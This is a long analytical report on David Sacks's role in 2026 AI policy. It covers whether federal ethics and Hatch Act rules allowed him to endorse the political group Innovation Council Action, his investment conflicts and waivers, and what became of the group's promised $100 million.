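Sacks was probably largely, but not solely, responsible for the delay. Fortune reported that Zuckerberg had also played a key role in lobbying Trump against the order. Another source told reporters that Trump hated regulation, in which case he needed little persuading from Sacks.

The delay lasted less than two weeks. On 2 June Trump signed an order that allowed the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to the Associated Press's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) attributes the shorter window to warnings from Sacks and industry leaders that three months was a very long time in AI development. The review remained voluntary, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off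 approach.

Sacks got a shorter review, but he did not stop the government from setting one up. The June order also made it harder for the group to keep its promise to score lawmakers on Trump's AI agenda, because a Republican who attacked the order would be opposing the president's policy while siding more closely with Sacks. Transformer's account of the group's posts that month does not suggest that it took a side. The group had been praising American AI companies and sharing positive news about AI and clips from Sacks's podcast.

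Later in June, policy moved further from Sacks's position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios reported that Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime that could eventually reach other AI companies. This was close to what Sacks had warned about in May, but it came from export law rather than the voluntary review. Neither the framework nor the group had taken a position on export law.

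Sacks's influence lasted longer on preemption. Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council official who had worked alongside him, kept pressing for federal law to override state AI laws. But after Mythos, Congress was no longer discussing only how to remove rules. By July, Bullock was writing about the Great American AI Act, a bill that combined sweeping preemption with federal safety rules for the most advanced models. He considered those safety rules the best federal proposal yet, but thought the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption of state laws. A lawmaker who voted for such a bill would give the group the preemption it wanted, but also the kind of new regulation it had promised to oppose.

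### The September dispute over slowing down

In September the argument shifted from testing AI models to slowing their development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, issued safety warnings that caused alarm in Washington, and AI companies called on the government to coordinate a slowdown.

*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. He and his *All-In* co-hosts spent much of an episode portraying the reaction as a planned campaign by "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Three days later, Huang interrupted a live interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump. The audience cheered as Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax".

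Trump repeated the charge on social media, this time about the fear that a superintelligent AI could threaten human existence. He also said he would not allow a slowdown and promised to create an "AI Force" (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*).

The president was now using the word "hoax", which had appeared on the pages the group withdrew six months earlier. He didn't necessarily get it from the group, since he has called many things hoaxes. But the message on those pages, which didn't match White House policy in March, would have fitted his statements in September.

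The group took Sacks's side in this dispute by repeating his warning about "regulatory capture". By this argument, large AI companies can afford expensive tests and lawyers, so they may welcome rules that smaller competitors can't meet. A coordinated slowdown could also protect the leading companies by stopping others from catching up, although it would hold back their own next models as well. These incentives are a good reason to be suspicious of rules that the leading companies help to write, but they are very weak evidence about whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

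The argument also fits awkwardly with the administration's usual defense of light regulation. *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (Gold, 2026) describes that defense as the claim that the leading AI labs are perfectly capable of policing themselves. If Sacks was right that some of those labs were stirring up panic to gain control of the rules, it is hard to see why the public should trust them to police themselves.

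Sacks and Trump agreed in September, so the group could follow both of them. Basu reported that people inside the labs feared this alliance would make any warning about catastrophic risk sound like opposition to Trump. A scorecard based on loyalty to Trump's AI agenda would have encouraged people to treat such warnings that way.

Trump still did not give Sacks's circle everything it might have wanted. Basu reported that Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* co-host, was among those mentioned for the new post of AI czar. Trump instead chose Clayton, his intelligence chief, which suggests that he saw AI partly as a security problem. On 6 November, three days after Democrats won sweeping midterm victories, Rowe (2026) reported in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the White House had called off an event with two of the best-known members of the council Sacks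 co-chairs.

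## Did federal law allow Sacks to promote the group?

Federal law probably allowed what Sacks is known to have done for the group. The Hatch Act restricted him only while he was on duty if he was still a temporary official when he praised the group's launch, and not at all if he had left the government. He was at more risk of breaking a separate ethics rule against using a government position to endorse an organization, because that rule also applies off duty. Asking donors for money while on duty would very likely have been illegal, but there is no public evidence that he did.

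### What the Hatch Act forbids

The Hatch Act, which Congress passed in 1939, lets most federal employees take an active part in campaigns under the U.S. Code section *Political activity authorized; prohibitions*. The same section bars them from using their "official authority or influence" to affect the result of an election. It also bars them from soliciting or accepting political contributions, with a narrow exception for union and employee committees. The next section forbids political activity on duty or in a government building.

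Under *Political Activities of Federal Employees*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee who uses his official title while taking part in political activity breaks the ban on using official authority. Off duty, he may found a political group, serve as one of its officers or endorse a candidate in an advertisement. He may also chair a fundraising committee, as long as he does not personally ask for or accept the money. Staff of some agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Council, face tighter limits. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, where Mitchell places Sacks's old post, is not one of those agencies.

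The regulations define political activity as activity "directed toward the success or failure" of a party, a candidate for partisan office or a "partisan political group". Campaigning on an issue not identified with a party doesn't count. If Innovation Council Action had stayed out of elections and only lobbied Congress for the March framework, the Hatch Act would have had little bearing on Sacks's endorsement.

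An organization is a partisan political group if it is affiliated with a party or candidate, was organized for a partisan purpose, or engages in partisan political activity. Innovation Council Action probably qualifies, because it announced on its first day that it would spend money to elect and defeat congressional candidates, nearly all of whom run under a party label. Hashim's report that its board includes an apparent fundraiser for Vance strengthens the case. The case is weaker because the group planned to judge lawmakers by their record on AI and not by their party, and nobody has found any election spending by it before Sacks spoke. But a group that helps candidates of both parties is still trying to win partisan elections, so even Leading the Future might meet the definition.

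The most important provision for Sacks is that special government employees must follow these rules only when they are on duty. For example, the regulations let a member of a special commission run for office as a party's candidate, which a regular employee may not do, as long as he campaigns only on his own time.

An employee is "on duty" here when he is either in a pay status, other than paid leave and similar absences, or representing the government in an official capacity. An unpaid adviser can therefore be on duty.

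An exception also allows White House employees to engage in political activity on duty and in their offices if their pay comes from the budget of the Executive Office of the President and their responsibilities continue outside normal hours. They still may not solicit contributions or use their authority to affect an election. Budowich, as a deputy chief of staff, probably qualified. Sacks would have qualified only if he drew a White House salary, because the exception does not cover unpaid advisers.

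### The rule on endorsements

A separate rule in the executive branch's standards of ethical conduct, 5 CFR 2635.702, bars an employee from using his government position, his title or the authority of his office to endorse a product, service or enterprise, and from letting others use them that way. The rule makes exceptions for officials whose statutory job is to promote something and for recognition under government programs, but neither seems to fit Sacks.

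In one of the rule's own examples, an assistant attorney general who admires a novel about organized crime may not mention his government position in an endorsement on the book's jacket. The only objection is that mentioning it would lend the book the authority of the Justice Department.

This rule is broader than the Hatch Act in two ways that matter for Sacks. It isn't about elections, so it doesn't matter whether the group was partisan. It also applies to special government employees on days when they do no government work. The rule doesn't define "enterprise", so it is less certain that the term covers a political nonprofit, but its ordinary meaning is broad enough to include one.

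### Was Sacks still a government employee?

Both sets of rules bind only government employees, so Sacks's legal position on 29 March depends on the terms of his seat on PCAST. In the order that created the current council, the White House said members would be unpaid and called the outside ones "non-Federal", which makes them sound like private citizens. But Trump's first-term council also had unpaid outside members, and under the Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), the president was to appoint every member except the chair, the White House science director, as a special government employee.

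The members of the new council are therefore probably special government employees too, but Trump's order does not specify their status, and advisory committees vary. The Department of Energy's charter for another of its science committees allows members to be special government employees, regular employees or representatives of outside institutions. The new council's charter and the members' appointment papers would show which they are.

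Trump's order made his science adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto the co-chairs. Once Sacks stopped being special adviser, the order no longer entitled him to a seat, so Trump would have needed to reappoint him or change the arrangement to keep him on. If Trump reappointed him as an outside member, Sacks probably became a special government employee again within days of telling Bloomberg that he no longer was one.

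Sacks may also never have stopped being a special government employee, because reaching 130 days does not end that status automatically. Fortune (2025) quoted a Commerce Department ethics briefing under which someone who "unexpectedly serves more than 130 days" keeps the status for the rest of the 365-day period.

The table shows how the Hatch Act and the endorsement rule would apply to each status Sacks might have had, assuming Innovation Council Action is a partisan political group.

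| Sacks's status | Praising the group's election plans | Asking for donations to the group | Using a government title to endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal job | Allowed | Allowed | Outside both rules |
| Special government employee, off duty | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden by the ethics rule |
| Special government employee, on duty | Forbidden, unless the White House exception covers him | Forbidden | Forbidden by both rules |
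| Regular White House employee | Allowed off duty, and usually on duty | Forbidden at all times | Forbidden by both rules |

### The conversations in 2025

Sacks was a special government employee in the summer of 2025, when he reportedly had the conversations with Budowich that led to the group. Those conversations were probably legal, because even a regular federal employee may help found a political group in his own time and suggest people to invite to a fundraiser, and Sacks had more freedom than that when off duty.

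If Sacks and Budowich talked at work, whether the conversation was legal depends on its subject. Both could discuss how to persuade Congress to override state AI laws, because that is policy. Discussing which members of Congress to defeat would be political activity. Budowich could probably do that at work because of the White House exception, but Sacks could do it only if the exception covered him too. Nobody has reported where the two men talked, at what time of day, or whether they discussed particular races.

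The dispute over Sacks's 130 days has little bearing on whether he could legally promote the group. An hour of government calls can count as one of the 130 days, but it doesn't keep an adviser on duty for the rest of the day, so Sacks could still have planned a political group that evening. The day count would matter much more if he had served long enough to become a regular employee, because the bans on soliciting money and using official authority would then have applied off duty too. Under the Commerce Department's guidance, accidentally exceeding the limit would be unlikely to make him a regular employee. The guidance would help him less if he had always intended to stay longer.

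That October, a White House official told NBC News that donors to Leading the Future should "think twice." Nothing connects Sacks with the remark, but it raised a more serious Hatch Act problem than anything he is known to have said to Budowich. The act bars officials from using their authority to influence an election, and a warning to the donors of a committee that supports Democrats could be an attempt to do that.

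### The statement of 29 March

Sacks's statement came out on a Sunday, so he was probably off duty. But if the "we" in "We welcome its support" meant the administration, an investigator could argue that he was representing the government in an official capacity and was therefore on duty by definition, even on a Sunday.

That argument is fairly weak. Sacks had just lost the job that let him speak for the administration on AI, and one pronoun is little evidence that he was still doing so. He also did not mention the elections, which helps his case, but the group had just announced its midterm plans, and it would be strange to read his praise as unrelated to them.

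Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, has argued for a broad reading of the Hatch Act. In September 2026 the FBI director, Kash Patel, discussed FBI operations on Fox News when asked about the coming election. He did not expressly support anyone, but CREW's *The Trump administration’s midterms Hatch Act violation rampage* (2026) describes a complaint that he still broke the law, because the act "does not require magic words". No tribunal has endorsed that accusation. Patel was also a serving agency head, and the network introduced him as one. On CREW's own reasoning, the case against Sacks would be weaker than the case against Patel, unless Sacks too was using an official title.

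Titles come up often in these complaints. CREW (2026) also filed one against Stephen Miller, a White House deputy chief of staff, who attacked a Senate candidate on Fox News while the network identified him by his two official titles. Several reporters described Sacks as a White House adviser, but he isn't responsible for their choice of words. The case against him would be much stronger if the group's announcement called him the White House AI czar and he had agreed to that description, but very weak if it called him an investor.

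The date he approved the wording could also matter. If he approved it before 26 March, he did so while he was czar, possibly from his office and during a working day.

The endorsement rule is a bigger problem for Sacks, because it doesn't depend on whether he was on duty or the group was partisan. An employee breaks it by using "any authority associated with his public office", so Sacks could have broken it without giving his title. Readers would naturally take his references to "this administration" and "we" as official approval. If he was still an employee of any kind, this is the strongest legal objection to what he did. He could answer that he was giving a personal opinion about the group, which the law allows, but that defense would be stronger if he had written "I" instead of "we".

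### If he had asked for donations

Suppose Sacks had asked another member to give the group $5 million during a PCAST meeting. This would very likely have violated the Hatch Act, because he would have been on duty and expressly requesting a contribution to a partisan political group. The White House exception would not have protected him, since it does not cover solicitation. If he had made the request inside a government building, he could also have broken 18 U.S.C. 607, a criminal law against soliciting election money in federal offices.

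The Hatch Act would have allowed Sacks to make the same request at home that weekend, as long as he was a special government employee and was not speaking for the government. Regular White House employees cannot make such a request even when off duty. In November 2024 the Office of Special Counsel (2024), which enforces the Hatch Act, filed a complaint against Neera Tanden, President Biden's domestic policy adviser, for soliciting political contributions on social media. The agency said that the ban applied to federal employees "at all times".

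The wording of a request would also matter, because the regulations define "solicit" as to "request expressly". Telling a donor that "Taylor is doing important work" is probably not enough. The 29 March statement was closer to such praise than to a request for money. But employees also may not let their official titles be used in fundraising. If the group's fundraisers had sent donors the statement with a White House title attached, and Sacks had allowed it while on duty, he could have broken that rule even if he had not asked for money himself.

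Another Hatch Act provision bars a federal employee from soliciting political activity from anyone with a contract, license or similar application pending before the employee's own office. It would not cover a request from Sacks to a chipmaker waiting for a Commerce Department export license, because he did not work at Commerce, even though he had considerable influence over AI policy.

Campaign-finance law probably would not have stopped him either. Federal officeholders, candidates and national parties may not ask for donations above the federal limits to pay for federal elections. But "federal office" in this law means the presidency, the vice presidency or a seat in Congress, so an appointed adviser is not a federal officeholder. The law also limits a group's spending on advertisements, treating it as a contribution, if the group plans them with a candidate or a party, but not if it plans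 them only with a White House adviser.

The limits also cover agents of federal officeholders, so they would have applied to Sacks if Trump had authorized him to raise election money on his behalf. Similarly, the coordination rules would have applied if Sacks had passed a candidate's requests to the group with the candidate's authority. Congress wrote these rules mainly to stop politicians from trading favors for money, and they do little about an adviser who can influence policy but isn't running for office.

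### Who enforces the rules

The Office of Special Counsel, a permanent agency separate from the special counsels who run criminal investigations for the Justice Department, investigates Hatch Act complaints and can take cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board can remove an employee, bar him from federal employment for up to five years or fine him up to $1,000. The fine would matter little to Sacks, but he could lose his council seat under a ban if the seat makes him an employee.

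The agency traditionally sent its findings about senior White House staff to the president instead of the board. FEDweek quotes the agency as saying that taking these cases to the board would conflict with the president's legal authority over White House appointments. In practice, the president decided whether to punish people who might have been trying to help him.

Hampton Dellinger, who then led the agency, ended this practice in May 2024. He said in the announcement that White House employees "should be treated like every other government worker" (Office of Special Counsel, 2024). The complaint against Tanden followed that November. On 25 April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, the agency reversed the policy in *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement* (2025) and went back to reporting violations to the president.

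The change applies to "commissioned officers", the senior aides whom the president formally appoints to the White House staff. If Sacks was a commissioned officer while he was czar, any finding about his conduct in the summer of 2025 would go to Trump. If he wasn't, or if the complaint concerned only his time on the council, the agency could bring a case against him before the board. It could do so even after his departure, because it confirmed in *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Regarding Jurisdiction Over Former Employees* (2025) that it could still pursue former employees for what they did in government.

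The endorsement rule has weaker enforcement. The Office of Government Ethics can recommend discipline, but the employee's own agency decides whether to impose it. For a White House adviser, that agency is the White House. The Federal Election Commission handles civil violations of campaign-finance law.

The agency has been slow to resolve complaints against senior officials. In August 2026, CREW's *OSC must resolve pending Hatch Act complaints* listed six unresolved cases against Trump appointees. Five had been open for more than ten months, and the one against Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for more than a year. CREW frequently criticizes Trump, but it has filed complaints against Democratic appointees too, including Biden's press secretary Jen Psaki. On the day CREW sent its letter, the agency submitted disciplinary complaints against two other federal employees, according to Government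 Executive's *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials* (2026), so it had not stopped enforcing the law altogether.

No complaint or finding about Sacks's endorsement of the group appears to have become public. That does not clear him, since the agency could have received a complaint without announcing it, and watchdogs had more blatant cases to pursue that year. For example, CREW filed a complaint about a Justice Department lawyer who used his official account to tell Ohio voters to "elect him in November", meaning the Republican candidate for governor. To judge Sacks's two-sentence statement, an investigator would first need to see his appointment papers and find out who wrote the statement, when he approved it and what title the group gave him.

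## Did Sacks stand to profit from the policies the group promoted?

Sacks probably stood to gain from the policies Innovation Council Action promoted, because he and his firm kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies, many of which use AI. The size of any gain is unknown, because his public ethics filings do not give the value of those stakes and Congress had not passed the law the group wanted. Sacks had also sold some of the investments most likely to benefit, and he says government service cost him money. While he was czar, two White House waivers of a conflict-of-interest law let him make policy despite his remaining investments. That law covers only official work, so it would not have stopped him from endorsing the group even without the waivers.

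### What the conflict-of-interest law forbids

The main conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, is a criminal law, and nominees for senior posts promise in writing to obey it. In an agreement on file with the Office of Government Ethics, for example, a nominee for chairman of the Federal Reserve promises not to participate "personally and substantially" in any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect his finances, unless he has a written waiver or qualifies for an exemption.

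Giving advice counts as participating. A "particular matter" focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them, such as a single industry. A federal rule for AI developers would probably qualify, but a change to the income tax would not. An effect is "direct" only if a close causal link connects the official's action to his gain. If the gain depends on speculative events, or comes only from an effect on the general economy, the law doesn't apply.

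The law also treats the interests of certain other people and organizations as the official's own, including those of any organization he serves as a general partner. Sacks was a general partner at Craft Ventures throughout his time as czar, so the law covered the firm's investments as well as his own.

An official with a conflict can stay out of the matter, sell the investment or ask for a waiver, which would let him work on the matter despite the conflict. Before doing that work, he must fully disclose the investment and get a written waiver from the official responsible for his appointment. That official must first decide that the investment is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of the appointee's work.

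### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks sold investments and obtained waivers. The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed the crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever quotes it as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Sacks could therefore help write rules for all crypto companies, but the waiver did not clear him to work on a government case against a single company whose shares he held.

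According to The Daily Hodl (2025), Warrington wrote that Sacks and Craft had disposed of more than $200 million in crypto-related investments, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. Fortune (2025) reported that before Sacks joined the government, he and the firm had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and he had held shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase and the online broker Robinhood. He had also begun selling his interests in about 90 venture capital funds because they might invest in crypto later.

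Sacks kept shares in private crypto companies through Craft. According to a May 2025 letter from Senator Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Warrington acknowledged on the White House's behalf that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but judged the private shares acceptable because they made up less than 3.8% of Sacks's investment assets.

Even 3.8% of Sacks's investments could be a large sum: $38 million if he had $1 billion invested. Warren asked for the total because outsiders could not calculate the dollar value without it. Federal ethics regulations list the importance of the employee's role as a factor in deciding on a waiver, which weighed against Sacks because he was the president's chief adviser on the subject. Private shares are hard to sell, which is a practical reason for letting him keep them, but it also meant he was likely to still own them when any new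 crypto policy took effect.

The dates of his sales matter too. In an earlier letter to Sacks, also on the Senate Banking Committee site, Warren asked about Craft's investment in Bitwise, a crypto fund manager whose five largest holdings were the five tokens Trump had just named in announcements about crypto. Craft updated its website on 4 March to show that it had left Bitwise in January. If it sold before Trump's announcements, it missed any price rise they caused. Warren said it was still unclear when Sacks himself had sold. He has said he sold before joining the government to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*.

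Warren's May letter also cited a report that Sacks would co-host a dinner that evening where crypto investors would each pay $1.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. If the report was right, then almost a year before he endorsed Budowich's group, Sacks was raising election money from an industry that he still had investments in and whose rules he was helping to write.

His AI investments are more relevant to that group's agenda. Axios (2025) reported that a White House memo posted on 13 June 2025 showed he was selling his holdings in companies such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. He also sold shares in Amazon, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to the NPR story *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), which Michigan Public carried.

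These sales removed some of his most obvious conflicts over state AI laws. The companies that train the largest models would gain most directly from a ban on state rules for AI development. California's 2025 law on advanced models, for example, puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which few start-ups in a venture capital portfolio have.

### The New York Times investigation and the reply

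On 30 November 2025 The New York Times published an investigation into Sacks's investments and his work in government. The newspaper counted 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. It also reported that his public filings didn't give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates he sold the others, which made it hard to tell whether he had profited from his time in government.

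Part of the dispute is over what counts as an AI company. Gizmodo lists 438 "software or hardware" companies in the portfolio that also promote AI, as if they were separate from the 449. But the two figures total 887, and the portfolio has only 708 investments, so at least 179 companies must be in both groups. Most of the 438 are probably among the 449, which would mean that the Times classified them by how they describe themselves rather than by their label in the filings.

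The labels "software" and "AI" can both mislead. A company listed as software may still depend on AI for its value. But almost every software start-up now advertises some use of AI, and a payroll company that adds a chatbot may be little affected by a state AI law. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), a critical account of the council's members, reports that Craft also has a stake in the defense contractor Anduril. Anduril's fortunes depend far more on military contracts than on state rules for chatbots. The Times's count shows that Sacks was heavily exposed to the AI industry as a whole, but not how many of his companies had to obey the laws that the group wanted to override.

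Sacks's lawyers denied wrongdoing and called the Times article a "hit piece". In a four-page letter to the newspaper, they argued that the reporters had misunderstood the role of a special government employee, which exists to bring in private experts. They said the Times had removed a reference to a dinner between Sacks and Jensen Huang that never took place, and that Sacks had given up any podcast revenue from AI and crypto companies. They also accused the paper of playing down similar conflicts among Democratic advisers. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* quotes Sacks as saying that the reporters had "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline". The Times said it was confident in its reporting.

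The lawyers were right about why the temporary post exists, but the post's legality doesn't answer the claim in the Times article. The Times did not accuse Sacks of a crime. Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* points out that the article claimed he had helped shape policies that benefited his friends and many of his investments. The commentator thought this was too obviously true for Sacks to refute.

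Sacks's better answer is that he lost money. He said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". This is plausible, because he sold AI holdings during an AI boom, and special government employees, unlike regular officials, cannot defer capital gains tax on assets they sell to avoid a conflict. But he could have lost money by taking the job and still have owned companies that his policies would make more valuable. The conflict-of-interest law applies only to the investments an official still has.

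Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. Warrington acknowledged in his memo that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account of at least the crypto waiver. Warrington also wrote that the White House had consulted the ethics office but that the decision was the White House's to make.

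Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, went much further than the Times. She told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". The comparison is partly fair, because a valid waiver permits conduct that would otherwise be a crime. Unlike a pardon, however, a waiver requires full disclosure and a finding that the investment is small enough. A later administration could challenge a waiver if it found that Sacks had left something out of his disclosures.

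### How a policy could turn into a profit

The group's main cause was a federal law overriding state AI laws. Sacks could have profited from such a law through a series of steps, only some of which are documented.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sacks and Craft own stakes in companies with ties to AI | Documented for 2025 |
| Sacks helps shape the policy, and the group promotes it | Documented |
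| Congress overrides a state AI law | Had not happened by the midterms |
| A start-up's costs fall | Investors say they would, but without figures |
| The start-up's value rises | Inferred |
| Craft's stake gains value | Follows if the start-up's value rises |
| Sacks receives part of the gain | Inferred from how venture firms usually pay their partners |

Sacks's role in the policy is well established. NPR reported that he argued for an order against state AI laws and that the White House shelved the idea the first few times, before Trump signed one in December 2025.

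The claim about costs comes mainly from people with money at stake. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm had lobbied for the order, wrote on X that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". He has a point, since a small company has fewer customers to spread its legal bills across. But lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California largely did, and overriding a law with such an exemption saves those companies almost nothing.

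This example uses invented numbers to show how the later steps would work. A start-up worth $100 million sells software for screening job applicants and spends $500,000 a year on bias tests that a state AI law requires. Congress overrides the law, and the company stops the tests. If investors value the company at ten times its annual profit, the savings add $5 million to its value. A Craft fund that owns 10% of the company gains $500,000. Venture capital partners commonly keep about a fifth of a fund's profits, so Craft's partners would share about $100,000. Sacks would get part of that, plus the return on any of his own money in the fund.

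That is a trivial sum for a billionaire. The same saving at 400 companies would bring the partners $40 million, but most companies would probably save far less. Competitors would get the saving too and could cut their prices, so some of it would go to customers. The company might also keep running the tests, since ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The partners would usually collect nothing until the fund sold its shares at a profit.

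Sacks could gain much more if the policy made investors more confident about AI in general. The value of many start-ups might then rise, even if none saved money on compliance. In late 2025 he wrote on X that a reversal in the surge of AI investment "would risk recession". It would be very hard to prove that one policy had raised start-up values, and a gain that reached him only through the wider economy would fall outside the conflict-of-interest law.

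Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, Craft executives who later appeared on the group's board, presumably have similar interests through the firm. They were not government officials, so the law did not restrict them.

### What changed when he stopped being czar

When Sacks endorsed the group on 29 March 2026, he had just left his post as AI czar but was still a partner at Craft. *David Sacks is done as AI czar* described him as free to resume his life as an investor. If he no longer held any federal job, he could buy back the AI and crypto investments he had sold, and he no longer needed a waiver or had to report his holdings to the government. He would still have been barred from representing anyone before the government on a contract, case or similar matter between specific parties that he had worked on in office, but that ban doesn't cover general legislation such as a national AI law.

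If his seat on PCAST made him a special government employee again, the conflict-of-interest law still applied to his work for PCAST, but he could get a waiver more easily. For members of advisory committees, the appointing official may certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict, even if the investment is large. Members generally file confidential financial reports, so the public would probably not see what he owned. When the Revolving Door Project criticized his seat on PCAST in May 2026, it relied on the Times's count from the previous November.

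Such conflicts are less serious in a council that can only advise, though R&D World notes that the council can still influence access and financial considerations. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the magazine that the council was rife with conflicts of interest.

The conflict-of-interest law probably did not cover Sacks's endorsement, whatever his status, because praising a private political group is not government work. It is less clear whether the law covered his call to Trump that May, which helped stop the order on reviewing new AI models. If he called as a co-chair of the council, he was giving official advice on a matter that directly affected AI developers, and he would have needed a waiver or an exemption if he owned a stake in one. If he called as a private citizen, he could have owned shares in any of those companies without having to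 disclose them.

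## What did the group do with its promised $100 million?

Innovation Council Action does not appear to have spent any of its promised $100 million on the midterm elections. Transformer searched public records in June 2026 and found no campaign advertisements by the group and no donations to political committees. By November, it had still found no donations. The group did post videos, sponsor a policy event and register a lobbyist, and it may have paid influencers to spread its message. It could have spent far more on such advocacy than is publicly known, because it does not have to report its total spending until 2027.

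### What the group promised

Fox News reported that the group planned to spend more than $100 million in the midterms. The New York Times described the pledge more broadly, reporting that the group said it would spend at least $100 million during 2026 "on its activities", including a major advocacy push for the White House's March framework. Under the Times's description, an ad asking voters to call their senators about state AI laws would count toward the $100 million even if it didn't mention the election.

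The group was also unlikely to spend the whole sum on campaigns, because election work can't make up most of a 501(c)(4)'s activity. If it spent exactly $100 million, and the tax authorities judged its activity by its spending, less than $50 million could go to elections. A separate super PAC that raised its own money would not have had this limit, and when the group launched, people expected it to create one. But a super PAC would have had to name its donors, which Budowich did not want to do.

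### What the public records show

Innovation Council PAC was the obvious vehicle for election spending. It listed the same website as the nonprofit, and Charles Gantt, its treasurer since October 2025, was also a director of the nonprofit.

Transformer found that on 29 April 2026, a month after the launch, Gantt filed to dissolve the nonprofit. Eleven minutes later he filed to revoke the dissolution. The next day he filed to terminate the committee. Hashim later reported that the committee had never raised or spent any money.

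Nobody has explained the 11-minute dissolution. Gantt may have filed the wrong paperwork by mistake, since he was closing the committee that same week. The committee's closure is only weak evidence that the group had given up on elections, because registering a new committee is easy and the nonprofit could have bought advertisements itself.

By mid-June, Transformer could find no federal election spending by the group, no donations to other committees and no advertising on Meta or Google. Five AI super PACs had spent more than $44 million on the midterms by then.

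A spokesperson for the group told Transformer that reporting on its spending and structure "remains accurate" and "was never tied to the PAC in question". The spokesperson also blamed the story on people who kept trying to sell it to "more reputable publications". Transformer said it had received no tip and had just looked at the Federal Election Commission's website.

The reply could be true, since the group may always have meant to spend the money some other way, although the committee was plainly connected to it. But the spokesperson did not name any advertisement or donation, which would have been the easiest way to answer the story.

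On 6 November, three days after the election, Hashim wrote that the money "never materialized" and that Transformer had still found no record of the group donating to other committees. This is good evidence that the group was not a major election spender for most of the year, but weaker evidence about the last three weeks of the campaign. Super PACs' final reports before the vote covered donations only up to 14 October, and their next reports were not due until 3 December. If the group had given a super PAC $40 million on 20 October, voters could have seen the resulting advertisements, but neither they nor Hashim could have found the gift in public filings by the time he wrote. Budowich's earlier nonprofit made its largest known gift to MAGA Inc. in the same weeks of the 2024 campaign.

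### What the group could spend without reporting it

The disclosure rules depend on what a nonprofit buys. They are strictest for advertisements about federal candidates and much looser for advocacy about policy.

| What the group might pay for | Where it would appear | When |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement urging a vote for or against a federal candidate | Its own report to the Federal Election Commission | Within 48 hours for $10,000 or more, or 24 hours for $1,000 or more close to the vote |
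| A television or radio advertisement that names a federal candidate shortly before the vote | Its own report to the Federal Election Commission | Within 24 hours, once the cost passes $10,000 |
| A gift to a super PAC | The super PAC's report | At the super PAC's next deadline |
| A campaign in a state election | State records | Varies by state |
| Direct lobbying of Congress | Federal lobbying reports | Every quarter |
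| A grant to another nonprofit | Its annual tax return | 2027 |
| Policy videos, sponsored events and influencers | Its annual tax return, usually within broader totals | 2027 |

If the group uses the calendar year, its 2026 tax return is due in May 2027, though the group can get an extension until November. The return may not show what individual influencers received, because a group that hires a marketing firm reports only its payments to the firm.

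Grants to other nonprofits could hide the group's election spending the longest. If the group gave $10 million to a second nonprofit, which then gave it to a super PAC, the super PAC would name the second nonprofit as its donor. The group's role would become public only when its tax return came out, about a year after the election.

So the group could have spent a large sum on advocacy in 2026 without it appearing in the records Transformer searched. But people would probably have noticed $100 million of advocacy. A national television campaign for the March framework, for example, would have been visible even if the group did not have to report the spending.

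### What it did in public

The group did little visible work, most of it online. In late April it posted a YouTube video that praised the achievements of American AI companies and included a clip of Trump. Transformer reported that the video had 15 views by mid-June. The group's X account was more active.

The group did more in the second half of the year. In August it sponsored an AI policy event with the right-wing news site Breitbart News. The speakers included Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In late October, about a week before the election, the group's director of government affairs, Nicholas Elliott, registered as a lobbyist.

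The registration suggests the group planned to keep trying to influence Congress after the midterms. It also means some of the group's spending should become public sooner, because lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026 are due in January. These reports generally cover contacts with lawmakers and officials, and the work behind them, but not campaigns urging the public to contact Congress.

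Nobody has published what the event or the videos cost. Sponsoring one event and employing a few people could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even a few million, but the activities described here seem unlikely to have cost anything near $100 million.

### Did it pay influencers?

Pro-industry political groups were already paying influencers to talk about AI. WIRED (2026) reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, gave content creators sample messages about competition with China. One of them ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" WIRED learned of the campaign when SM4, which was recruiting for it, invited the article's author to take part. Several other creators who had been similarly approached then confirmed the details.

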